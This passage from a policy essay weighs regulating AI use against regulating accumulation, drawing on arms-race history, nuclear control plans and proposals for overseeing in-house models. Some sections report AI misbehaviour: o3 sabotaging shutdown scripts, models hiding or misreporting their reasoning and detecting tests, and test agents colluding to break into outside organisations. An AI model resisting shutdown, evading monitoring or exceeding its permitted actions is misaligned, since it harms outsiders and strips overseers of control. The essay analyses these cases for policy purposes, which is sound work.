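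Klyman and Piliero concede that governments can do very little about a model after its open release. This supports their opponents' case, because a government that waits for misuse may have missed its last chance to control the model. They also accept that limiting who builds frontier models is at least possible, since few countries make the necessary chips, and they want risk assessments before release. They still prefer rules on behaviour because many models only one generation behind the best are already free to download.

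### Known benefits against uncertain harms

A limit on development is sure to have drawbacks, and it may prevent a harm that would never have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developer's intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but further research could settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because no amount of research would bring its probability to zero or one.

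The asteroid comparison is weaker than it looks. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path without bringing it closer, but developers may have to build a much more capable model to find out whether it is dangerous.

The benefits at stake include defences against AI itself. Google has added language models to its fuzzers, programs that feed other software unusual input until something breaks, and the improved fuzzers find potential security problems more effectively than traditional methods. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that earlier fuzzers, which anyone could download, were already finding flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have gained a lot from these tools because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Still, the internet's early years were painful, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

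The journalist Derek Thompson objects that AI's new abilities surprise even its developers, so the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide. He thinks this could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies sell. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, a balance governments can influence. They say their view never depended on AI spreading slowly. In *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong rejects their premise but thinks their policy may be right anyway, because slowing defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

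A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument from uncertainty doesn't extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for transparency rules, which they support even at the development stage.

### Who gains from a limit

If the law let only a few approved companies hold powerful models, those companies would have a great deal of power over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people and firms that use AI to pursue their own interests at others' expense, and they would spread the technology widely to prevent this. They admit that encouraging open models helps against ordinary abuses of power but could also release a superintelligence that nobody controls, if such a thing is possible. They don't expect a compromise to work.

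Leaving accumulation unregulated can also concentrate power, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that competitors catch up within months. This is a reasonable reply, but it would fail if one developer used its models to speed up its research so much that competitors could no longer catch up.

For Dodge and Hochberg the beneficiary would be China. American companies would obey an AI treaty because American law would enforce it, they argue, while the Chinese government would sign, cheat and use the time to catch up. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They also think verification is almost impossible, because inspectors can't usefully count or cap computing time, model weights and engineering talent. (That passage comes from a middle section which, according to the article's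 own footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote.)

However, they only partly support the use position. They call rules on the use of models "a weak reed", because people can easily get round the safeguards on all current models. They want the United States to deny China and other adversaries chips, cloud computing, software and talent, which would limit accumulation by rivals alone. This policy depends on policing computing power, which is a little odd given that they say nobody can police it and report smuggling and evasion through cloud services. Their best defence is probably that export controls rely on American and allied enforcement, whereas a treaty would need inspectors inside China.

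A rival can also cheat on a ban on use. Supporters of such a ban can say that a forbidden attack has a victim who may notice and complain, while secretly training a model does not. This argument is weaker for espionage, which works best when the victim never finds out.

### Free speech and *Bernstein v. United States*

American opponents of controls on models also argue that publishing computer code is a form of speech. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish online an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle. According to SAN (2026), the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence first, so he sued.

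A federal judge ruled in Bernstein's case that code is speech under the First Amendment. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the limits on publishing code were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules again and the rehearing never finished. The case ended a few years later on procedural grounds. Bernstein got most of what he wanted in practice, but there was no final appellate ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

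His argument fits model weights less well than it fitted Snuffle. Courts have protected code when it resembles ordinary communication and its expressive value outweighs its function. Programmers can learn ideas by reading source code, but nobody reads billions of learned numbers that way. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees no reason to protect the distribution of weights automatically, though he distinguishes it from academic research and human-readable code. Supporters of protection could answer that researchers study published weights to learn how models work. No court has decided the question, and the lawsuit over the June directive made no First Amendment argument, SAN reports.

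Even if courts ruled that model weights are protected speech, the ruling might not protect much stockpiling. Bernstein wanted to publish code he had already written, whereas a cap on training compute restricts how a company runs its machines. The cap would therefore probably be easier to defend under the Constitution than a ban on publication.

Kapoor and Narayanan use the episode mainly as a lesson in policy. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping after the government gave up most of its restrictions. This is a good example of officials underestimating a benefit, but it doesn't show how often they are right to worry.

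### When one use is too many

The most serious objection to regulating use is that enforcement may come too late. Society can tolerate some burglaries because the harm is limited and the police can catch the burglar afterwards. With some weapons, a single use could do too much harm for this approach to work. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time". If an AI model could help someone start a pandemic, prosecuting that person afterwards would do little good.

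A rule on use also assumes that the user fears the penalty. Dodge and Hochberg describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of attacking about thirty targets, and broke into roughly four. These break-ins were already crimes, and the hackers had a government's support.

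The "user" might even be the model. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got round the script in 7 of 100. These tests were contrived and don't show that a model would do the same in ordinary work. But a fine or a prison sentence can't deter a program, so a law on misuse could influence it only through the people who run it.

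Narayanan and Kapoor reply that punishment was never meant to be the main protection. They rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A person who wants a biological weapon needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as advice from an AI model. Governments can improve screening of synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. These measures can stop an attack before anyone is hurt, even if the attacker learned from a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor think a limit on models depends on a single chokepoint, and that one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it.

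This is a strong reply for biology, where an attacker has to obtain physical things. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which can happen entirely on computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools and power grids have poor defences, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. So the protection they prefer isn't fully in place yet, and they estimate that the limits they reject could give defenders a few more months. That delay may be worth having if defenders use it to make repairs, and for this reason Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in testing models before release.

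In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that safety regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. They had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they proposed monitoring the adoption rate. That rate would give little warning of an attack because, as they wrote a year later, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

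## The case for limiting accumulation

Supporters of limits on accumulation argue that a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone misuses it. A rival who sees the build-up may become frightened and start another. A government that lets the capability spread may also be unable to act by the time it decides to. Concern about frightened rivals goes back to the armies of Europe before 1914, and the risk of waiting too long has become central to the debate on frontier AI.

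### Fear before 1914

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, wrote in *Twenty-Five Years, 1892-1916* (1925) that "militarism and the armaments inseparable from it made war inevitable". Each country armed to feel safe, which made every country afraid. One country enlarges its army and builds railways to carry troops to the frontier, and its neighbour does the same. The first complains that it was only taking precautions, and the neighbour replies that it was too, and that the first country started it. Grey thought that Germany had no reason to fear anyone after it defeated France in 1870, but that it finally "became afraid that she would presently be afraid" and attacked while it still expected to win.

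He used this account to answer critics who said a large conscript army would have let Britain deter Germany. Such an army would have needed at least 500,000 men and more than double the actual budget, and ministers could have got the money only by telling Parliament year after year that Germany was the likely enemy. For the first six or seven years, the new army would have been less fit for a serious war than the small volunteer army it replaced. Grey was sure Germany would have attacked during those years. In his view, a build-up is most dangerous while it is incomplete, because the rival can see what is coming and still has time to prevent it.

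Grey was defending his own record. *Postponing the Evil Day*, a study of his foreign policy, describes that record as contested and says his detractors have been much louder than his defenders. His explanation also includes distrust among the great powers. He thought this distrust would have made a conference on keeping the peace fail, which suggests that it came before at least some of the arms.

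The founders of the League of Nations wrote a similar view into Article 8 of its Covenant in 1919. Members recognised that peace "requires the reduction of national armaments to the lowest point consistent with national safety". The League's Council would draw up reduction plans for each country, and a government that adopted its plan could not exceed the limits without the Council's consent. Members promised to share "full and frank information" about their weapons and about any industries they could convert to war production. They also agreed that there were grave objections to letting private companies make munitions.

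Article 8 set no numerical limits on arms, and governments never agreed on any. The notes to the State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* describe a disarmament conference that opened in February 1932, where Germany, which the peace treaty had already largely disarmed, demanded equal rights. The talks made little progress after Hitler took power the following January. In October 1933 Germany walked out, blaming the heavily armed states for refusing to disarm.

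Some diplomats had expected this difficulty. In 1924 they drafted a protocol (not the 1925 ban on poison gas) to guarantee countries' security first, through peaceful settlement of disputes, so that the reductions in Article 8 could follow, but the protocol never came into force. Miller quotes the drafters explaining this plan in *The Geneva Protocol*.

### The security dilemma and Richardson's equations

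Grey's spiral can happen even if nobody wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Jervis thought its severity depended on whether attackers had the advantage over defenders, and on whether outsiders could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress protects its owner but can't be used to invade, so a neighbour has little reason to respond. If attackers have the advantage and all weapons look alike, even a peaceful government has to consider striking first.

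AI clearly does badly on the second test, because Ferret's file is the same whatever its owner intends. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that flaw-finding tools help defenders more than attackers, the dilemma may be fairly mild.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, had already turned the spiral into mathematics. In *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939) he described two rival countries with a pair of equations:

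dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second country's arms, and l measures how strongly the second reacts to the first's. The coefficients a and b measure how much the cost of each country's own arms restrains it. The constants g and h represent grievances, which would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms. A negative g or h represents goodwill.

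The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If ab > kl, restraint outweighs reaction and the countries settle at these levels wherever they start. If kl > ab and both have grievances, no resting point exists at or above zero, and their arms grow without limit.

Suppose that a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 1. If k = l = 0.4, then kl is 0.16, which is less than ab at 0.25, and each side's arms settle at 1/(0.5 − 0.4) = 10. If k = l = 0.6, then kl is 0.36, which exceeds ab. The equation for each side becomes dx/dt = 0.1x + 1, so each side's arms grow faster the more it has. In the table, both countries start at zero and the coefficients are yearly rates.

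| Year | Each side's arms if k = l = 0.4 | Each side's arms if k = l = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

The two cases look almost identical after a year. If both countries agree in year 20 of the runaway race to destroy half their arms, and nothing else changes, they will replace the arms they destroyed in less than six years. A reduction therefore needs a lasting limit, or something that makes each side react less to the other, such as reliable information about what the other has.

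Limits do more when relations are fairly good. If k and l stay at 0.6 but g = h = −1, so that each country feels some goodwill, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x − 1. If both sides have fewer than 10 units, their arms shrink to nothing, and if both have more than 10, they race. The countries' attitudes are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on the size of the stocks. This is the model's best support for limiting accumulation early.

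Richardson fitted his equations to the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other from 1909 to 1913. The fit was very close, but those years contain only four yearly changes, and many rising curves would have fitted them. The equations also predict the size of the stocks but leave out war, so anyone who wants to limit the stocks still has to show that large ones are dangerous.

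### Do arms cause the conflict?

Hans Morgenthau thought that people like Grey had reversed cause and effect. "Men do not fight because they have arms," he wrote in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). He argued that they have arms because they think they must fight, and that if disarmed they would use their fists or make new weapons. On this view, disarmament talks will fail while the political quarrel lasts and are hardly necessary once it ends. The conference of 1932–33 fits this view well. So does the Washington Naval Treaty, since the powers that capped their battleships in 1922 settled several disputes over the Pacific at the same conference.

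A supporter of limits can accept much of this. Arms can make a quarrel more dangerous even if they didn't cause it. In Grey's account, Germany attacked when it did partly because it expected the military balance to get worse for it.

Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) distinguishes races for numbers from races for better technology. Huntington thought races for numbers were more likely to end in war, because the burden keeps growing until one side may prefer to fight. New technology tends to make old stocks obsolete and lets the weaker side start again. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it devalued its own large lead in older ships. Huntington also thought that short races were more dangerous than long ones, and that the danger was greatest at the start and when the challenger was about to catch up.

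AI developers compete for more chips and for better models. Huntington's argument is mildly reassuring about competition over models, since a new method can let a trailing company catch up. The exception is a developer whose models speed up its own research so much that no rival can match it. A cap on the number of chips might also push developers to compete on better technology, where limits are harder to write.

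Two 1961 books, Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race* and Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control*, shifted attention from how many weapons existed toward whether either side could gain by striking first. If two countries each have 20 missiles in open bases that an enemy could destroy in an hour, both governments will want to fire in a crisis before they lose their missiles. If each country instead has 200 missiles on hidden submarines, that pressure mostly disappears, although there are ten times as many weapons. Very low limits can also reward cheating, because ten secret missiles may be decisive against an opponent with ten but hardly matter against one with 500.

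None of these three writers opposed limits as such. Schelling and Halperin judged limits by whether they made war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. Their argument supports limits on weapons that reward a first strike and counts against a uniform cap. Applied to AI, it suggests that poorly guarded model weights may be worse than a larger stock of well-guarded ones, since a rival who could steal or sabotage a model would have a reason to do so before it was finished.

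### What the record of arms races supports

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether the two sides had been in an arms race beforehand. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race and in only 3 of the other 71.

Other researchers soon found that these figures depended heavily on how Wallace counted cases. He had split the world wars into many pairs of countries and treated each as a separate case. Paul Diehl (1983) combined such cases and measured build-ups differently. In his data, about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no mutual build-up before them. Susan Sample's reanalysis in 1997 again linked build-ups to war, though later work found little sign of the effect after 1945. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and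 Marc Hutchison (2005) looked only at long-standing rivals, which partly deals with the objection that enemies are likely both to arm and to fight. Rivals in an arms race were still more likely to go to war than other rivals.

Arms races probably add to the risk of war, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the arms may not be the cause. Grey's "inevitable" is too strong, since the American and Soviet governments raced for decades without fighting each other directly. The studies cover states and their armed forces, so they provide very little evidence about competition between companies, or about a capability that could escape its owner's control.

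### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

The American officials who first tried to control the atomic bomb had a more practical reason for limiting accumulation. They thought a ban on using or making bombs would be unenforceable if rival countries held everything they needed to make one. In early 1946 the State Department asked five consultants to propose a system of international control. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was its leading scientist. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious system, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check.

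They started from the overlap between peaceful and military work. A country that ran its own reactors and uranium plants would have most of what it needed for a bomb, and only its promise would stop it from going further. Its neighbours would know this, and their suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes of their own. Inspectors couldn't remove that suspicion. By one estimate, a single large enrichment plant would need 300 of them. Inspectors would also have had to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. They would have fallen behind the science too, since an inspector can't look for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would even want such dreary work.

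They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would do the dangerous work itself:

- It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries.
- It would build and run the plants that enriched uranium and the reactors that made plutonium.
- It would have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers.

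Countries and companies could still do medical research with radioactive materials, run small reactors, and operate power stations under licence. The power stations would use "denatured" fuel, mixed with other material to make it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would also spread its plants and stocks among countries so that no country could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

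This arrangement would have made violations much easier to recognise. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to work out what each mine is for. If only the Authority may mine it, Barnard and colleagues wrote, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". Other countries could then treat any other mine as a warning, and they would have time to respond. This seems to me the central advantage of limiting accumulation rather than use.

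The plan depended on uranium being the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could do the same. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, as it did with denaturing. Denaturing works for uranium, but in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, the kind that the method was supposed to make harmless.

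The plan failed for political reasons before anyone could test whether it was technically workable. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that any such system would speed up the end of the American monopoly. But the United States could have gone on making bombs until some later stage, while other countries opened their territory to the Authority's geologists. The Soviet Union rejected a revised version, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations. Morgenthau could have pointed out that the rivalry the plan was meant to remove also kept governments from adopting it.

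The later Non-Proliferation Treaty left enrichment plants and reactors under national control and relied on inspection, which Barnard and colleagues had said could not work alone. This arrangement has worked better than they expected, since most countries that could build a bomb have not. But India and Pakistan built bombs without joining the treaty, and North Korea, which joined, cheated and left, is close to the case they feared.

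### Crimes of possession

Domestic law often punishes possession even when no harm has occurred. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post. Possessing the bacteria was not itself a crime, however, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order.

The federal biological weapons statute, section 175 of the US criminal code, makes it a crime to develop, stockpile or possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon". The maximum sentence is life in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that purpose. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Since 2004 section 175c has banned possession of the smallpox virus for any purpose, except in work that the health secretary authorises,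 with a minimum sentence of 25 years.

These laws let the police act before anybody falls ill, and prosecutors do not have to prove a plot. They also risk punishing people who would never have hurt anyone. The smallpox ban can be so strict because hardly anyone has a good reason to keep the virus. Few AI developers would fail a test of peaceful purpose, since almost all of them have a good reason to keep a frontier model.

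The 2001 offence fits the products of a model better. Under a similar law, a court could ask whether Ferret's owner had a peaceful reason to keep 400 unreported flaws for as long as it did. The company could easily justify taking a week to check them, but it would struggle to justify leaving them unreported for six months.

### Keeping the option to stop

An early argument for applying such limits to AI development concerned the weaknesses of testing. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, made it in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an undated essay about the first wave of AI policy. The essay warns that some dangerous abilities appear only in real use, that further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200, and that an advanced model might recognise a test and behave better during it. Even if the tests work and the company shelves the model,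 someone may steal it or let it leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. These are good reasons to distrust a check just before release, but they could equally justify better tests and tighter security, so CFG needs a further argument to show that the model should never be built.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes a case for limiting accumulation. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, but his August 2026 paper addresses the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He has in mind an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, with AI chips gathered in monitored data centres and limits on research that would undermine the ban. People could still run existing models.

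He concentrates on training because it is much harder to hide than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, a government that wants to contain it has to watch even small clusters of chips. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Even if a government deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove that to a rival.

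Barnett identifies fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

Governments may lose track of existing chips through smuggling and ordinary sales. This hasn't happened yet, because most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but a hidden minority of chips could be enough for one large training run. Barnett also notes that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. This is a problem for his proposal, because talk of future restraint could itself start the kind of build-up that Grey described. New chips are easier to track, since few factories can make them and competitors would probably need decades to develop a different process. Export controls help to keep production concentrated, but they also give excluded countries a reason to build their own factories.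 Owners might make the monitoring devices on chips give false readings. This is the least worrying of the hardware problems, because inspectors could instead watch a rival switch its chips off, although that would be expensive for everyone who relied on them.

The compute limit itself may also stop working. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute, and estimates of this progress range from 3 to 60 times a year. At the low estimate, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in about four years, and at the high estimate, in just over one. This is the best supported of Barnett's pathways, because it needs no accident or bad actor, and nobody can unlearn a method. Distributed training, which spreads one run across many small clusters, is a more manageable threat because it still needs a great many chips, and governments could lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring.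 An entirely new way of building AI that needs less compute would be worse, but Barnett admits this is speculative. Models can also gain ability by running for longer, though if the dangerous abilities take a lot of computing, they may appear only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

To slow all this, governments would have to restrict research, and they might fail. Barnett thinks few enough people can advance the frontier that governments could track and interview them. This is probably the most intrusive part of his plan, but he considers some version of it necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. Barnard and colleagues were willing to put every uranium mine under international ownership, but they thought attempts to suppress scientific curiosity were bound to fail, and they limited their monopoly on research to explosives.

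Barnett thinks it is almost impossible to reverse the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release or theft, or the release of one that can copy itself and obtain computers without human help. This is convincing for published weights, but less certain for a model that one company has kept under tight security, because the company may have the only copies, even if it can't prove this to a foreign government. Some dangers also fade as developers fix their software, though a model that can help design a pathogen may stay dangerous for much longer. For self-copying models, Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough. His argument about these models depends on a combination of abilities that he expects in the future, but a government could hardly wait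 to see it demonstrated before acting.

Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that somebody could modify to do so. He assumes that existing models fall outside this definition, but companies already use their models to help build successors. If one of those models qualifies, it is already too late for governments to control only training, which would have been easier.

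**Politics.** The remaining pathways concern governments' willingness to act. People and businesses may come to depend on AI, though they would lose less under a limit if they could keep existing models. AI companies are already lobbying against a limit, but a determined legislature can overcome this. Rival states may refuse inspections. Barnett argues that such a refusal needn't be permanent, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Governments may also be unwilling to punish violations, in extreme cases by force. Schelling and Halperin's concern applies here, because a threat to attack data centres gives their owners a reason to hide them. AI development may also spread to more countries, or the United States and China may go to war. Either would make an agreement much harder, and cheap preparations today would do little to prevent it.

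Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip-making concentrated, develop monitoring devices, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks between Washington and Beijing. He doesn't ask them to stop AI development now. He describes the costs as relatively small, but they would fall unevenly, because he would discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing from large cloud companies instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would see that as a concentration of power.

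These measures mostly protect the government's hold on chips. They would not stop better methods from spreading or a company from training the model that nobody can verifiably delete. To prevent that, governments would have to impose the limit in time, relying on company reports and tests for warning. Yet Barnett says that tests often miss important abilities and that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. If he is right, keeping the option open may require limiting training before there is proof of danger, a much greater sacrifice than he asks governments to make today. If tests do give reliable warning, his less demanding measures could be enough.

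## The case for controlling internal use

A limit on training applies before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, and a ban on misuse may come too late. Supporters of controls on internal use would apply them between the two, when a company has finished a model and is about to use it in-house. Companies could still build models and keep the weights, but they would have to meet certain conditions before their staff relied on a new model, and outsiders would check what they did with it afterwards.

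### Two dangers inside the company

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, made this case in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025). It expects AI companies to use their most advanced models internally first, and never to release some of them. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest staff. A company that can automate their work gains a lead that makes further progress easier, and it may then prefer to keep its best model from customers and rivals.

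Their first scenario is a loss of control. Suppose a company uses a model for AI research without noticing that it is "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The model then has access to code and computers, and perhaps to the training of its own successor. If the company also uses it in place of human safety researchers, a scheming model will be responsible for detecting scheming.

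In the second scenario, AI that speeds up research gives one company enormous capabilities before any government knows about them. Stix and colleagues think this concentration of power could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. This scenario is more speculative than the first because it depends on what managers would do with an advantage that no company has had yet. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally. This lack of information weakens their forecasts but is also a good argument for the disclosure they ask for.

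Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for scheming before using them internally, and decide which employees can use which models and for what. A dedicated board and a technical team would supervise this. The company would also share its test results confidentially with government agencies and draw up emergency plans with them. Many of these recommendations come from industries that handle dangerous materials. For example, a laboratory that works with lethal bacteria has to control who handles them even if it never sells anything.

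The paper also reviews more than 20 laws and bills and finds that "deploy" could be read to cover more than public release in most of them. SB 53, which came later, doesn't allow that reading, but it has separate duties that cover internal use.

In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Acharya and Delaney worry more about theft and sabotage. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's leading mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months. Acharya and Delaney regard unreleased models like this one as both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. An intruder who tampers with a model that helps build the next one may affect every later generation.

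Supporters of controlling internal use want more outside oversight of in-house models and better protection against theft. These aims conflict to some extent, because each inspector with access to a model is another person a spy could target. That is a reason to limit how many people have access, but it hardly justifies letting only the company know about the model.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and the agents had gone beyond the test.

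METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been able to use a shared message board for months during training, which OpenAI discovered only after the breach.

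METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. This looks more like cheating in an exam than like the long-term deception in Apollo's first scenario. But the scenario also assumes that a company can't see what its models are doing, and the evidence for that assumption is strong.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three unnamed organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the tests dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta reported a similar break-in on 5 August. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

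These cases are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders without being released. Hacking laws are mostly aimed at people who intend to break in, so they deal poorly with these cases, in which staff neither ordered the break-ins nor noticed them at the time. Some of the disclosures came after long delays, which suggests that companies also need a reporting deadline. However, the harm was limited, and breaches were rare compared with the number of test runs.

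All of these cases happened during tests of what a model can do, which most proposals would require before internal use. A law that prohibited ordinary work with a new model but exempted testing would have prevented none of them. To prevent such cases, the law would also need standards for the tests themselves, such as how thoroughly a company has to cut a model off from the internet.

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after it found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Testers found that about half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez reports that the testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She blames competition,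 and points out that OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

### Models that may never go on sale

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. The halt protects customers, but OpenAI still has the model and could use it in-house.

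Other models may end up in the same position. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources with knowledge of debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been hard to contain, and the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some employees think the companies can solve this, while others want them to stop training new models. A third option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

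Mills's sources are anonymous, and employees who talk to reporters about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues. But neither company disputed the main point in its reply. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

If companies kept their best models in-house, most of the heavier duties in current law would never apply. The public would be safer from misuse by customers, but both of Apollo's scenarios would become more likely.

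### AI that helps to build AI

The most valuable use of an in-house model is to help build its successor. It can write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and if the next model does this better, the one after that may arrive sooner. While people still choose the experiments and check the results, the cycle can go only as fast as they work. In full recursive self-improvement, AI takes over those steps too, so that limit disappears and people may no longer understand what they have built.

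Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, and Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages.

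An outside review supports part of this. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. *A machine without a Sabbath*, an opinion piece in The Times of Israel, puts the speed-up at about 1.9 times and says METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it. Much of the detail was redacted in the published version. On 10 November Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, that it had met its own threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, based on its overall rate of progress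 and what it expected from future models.

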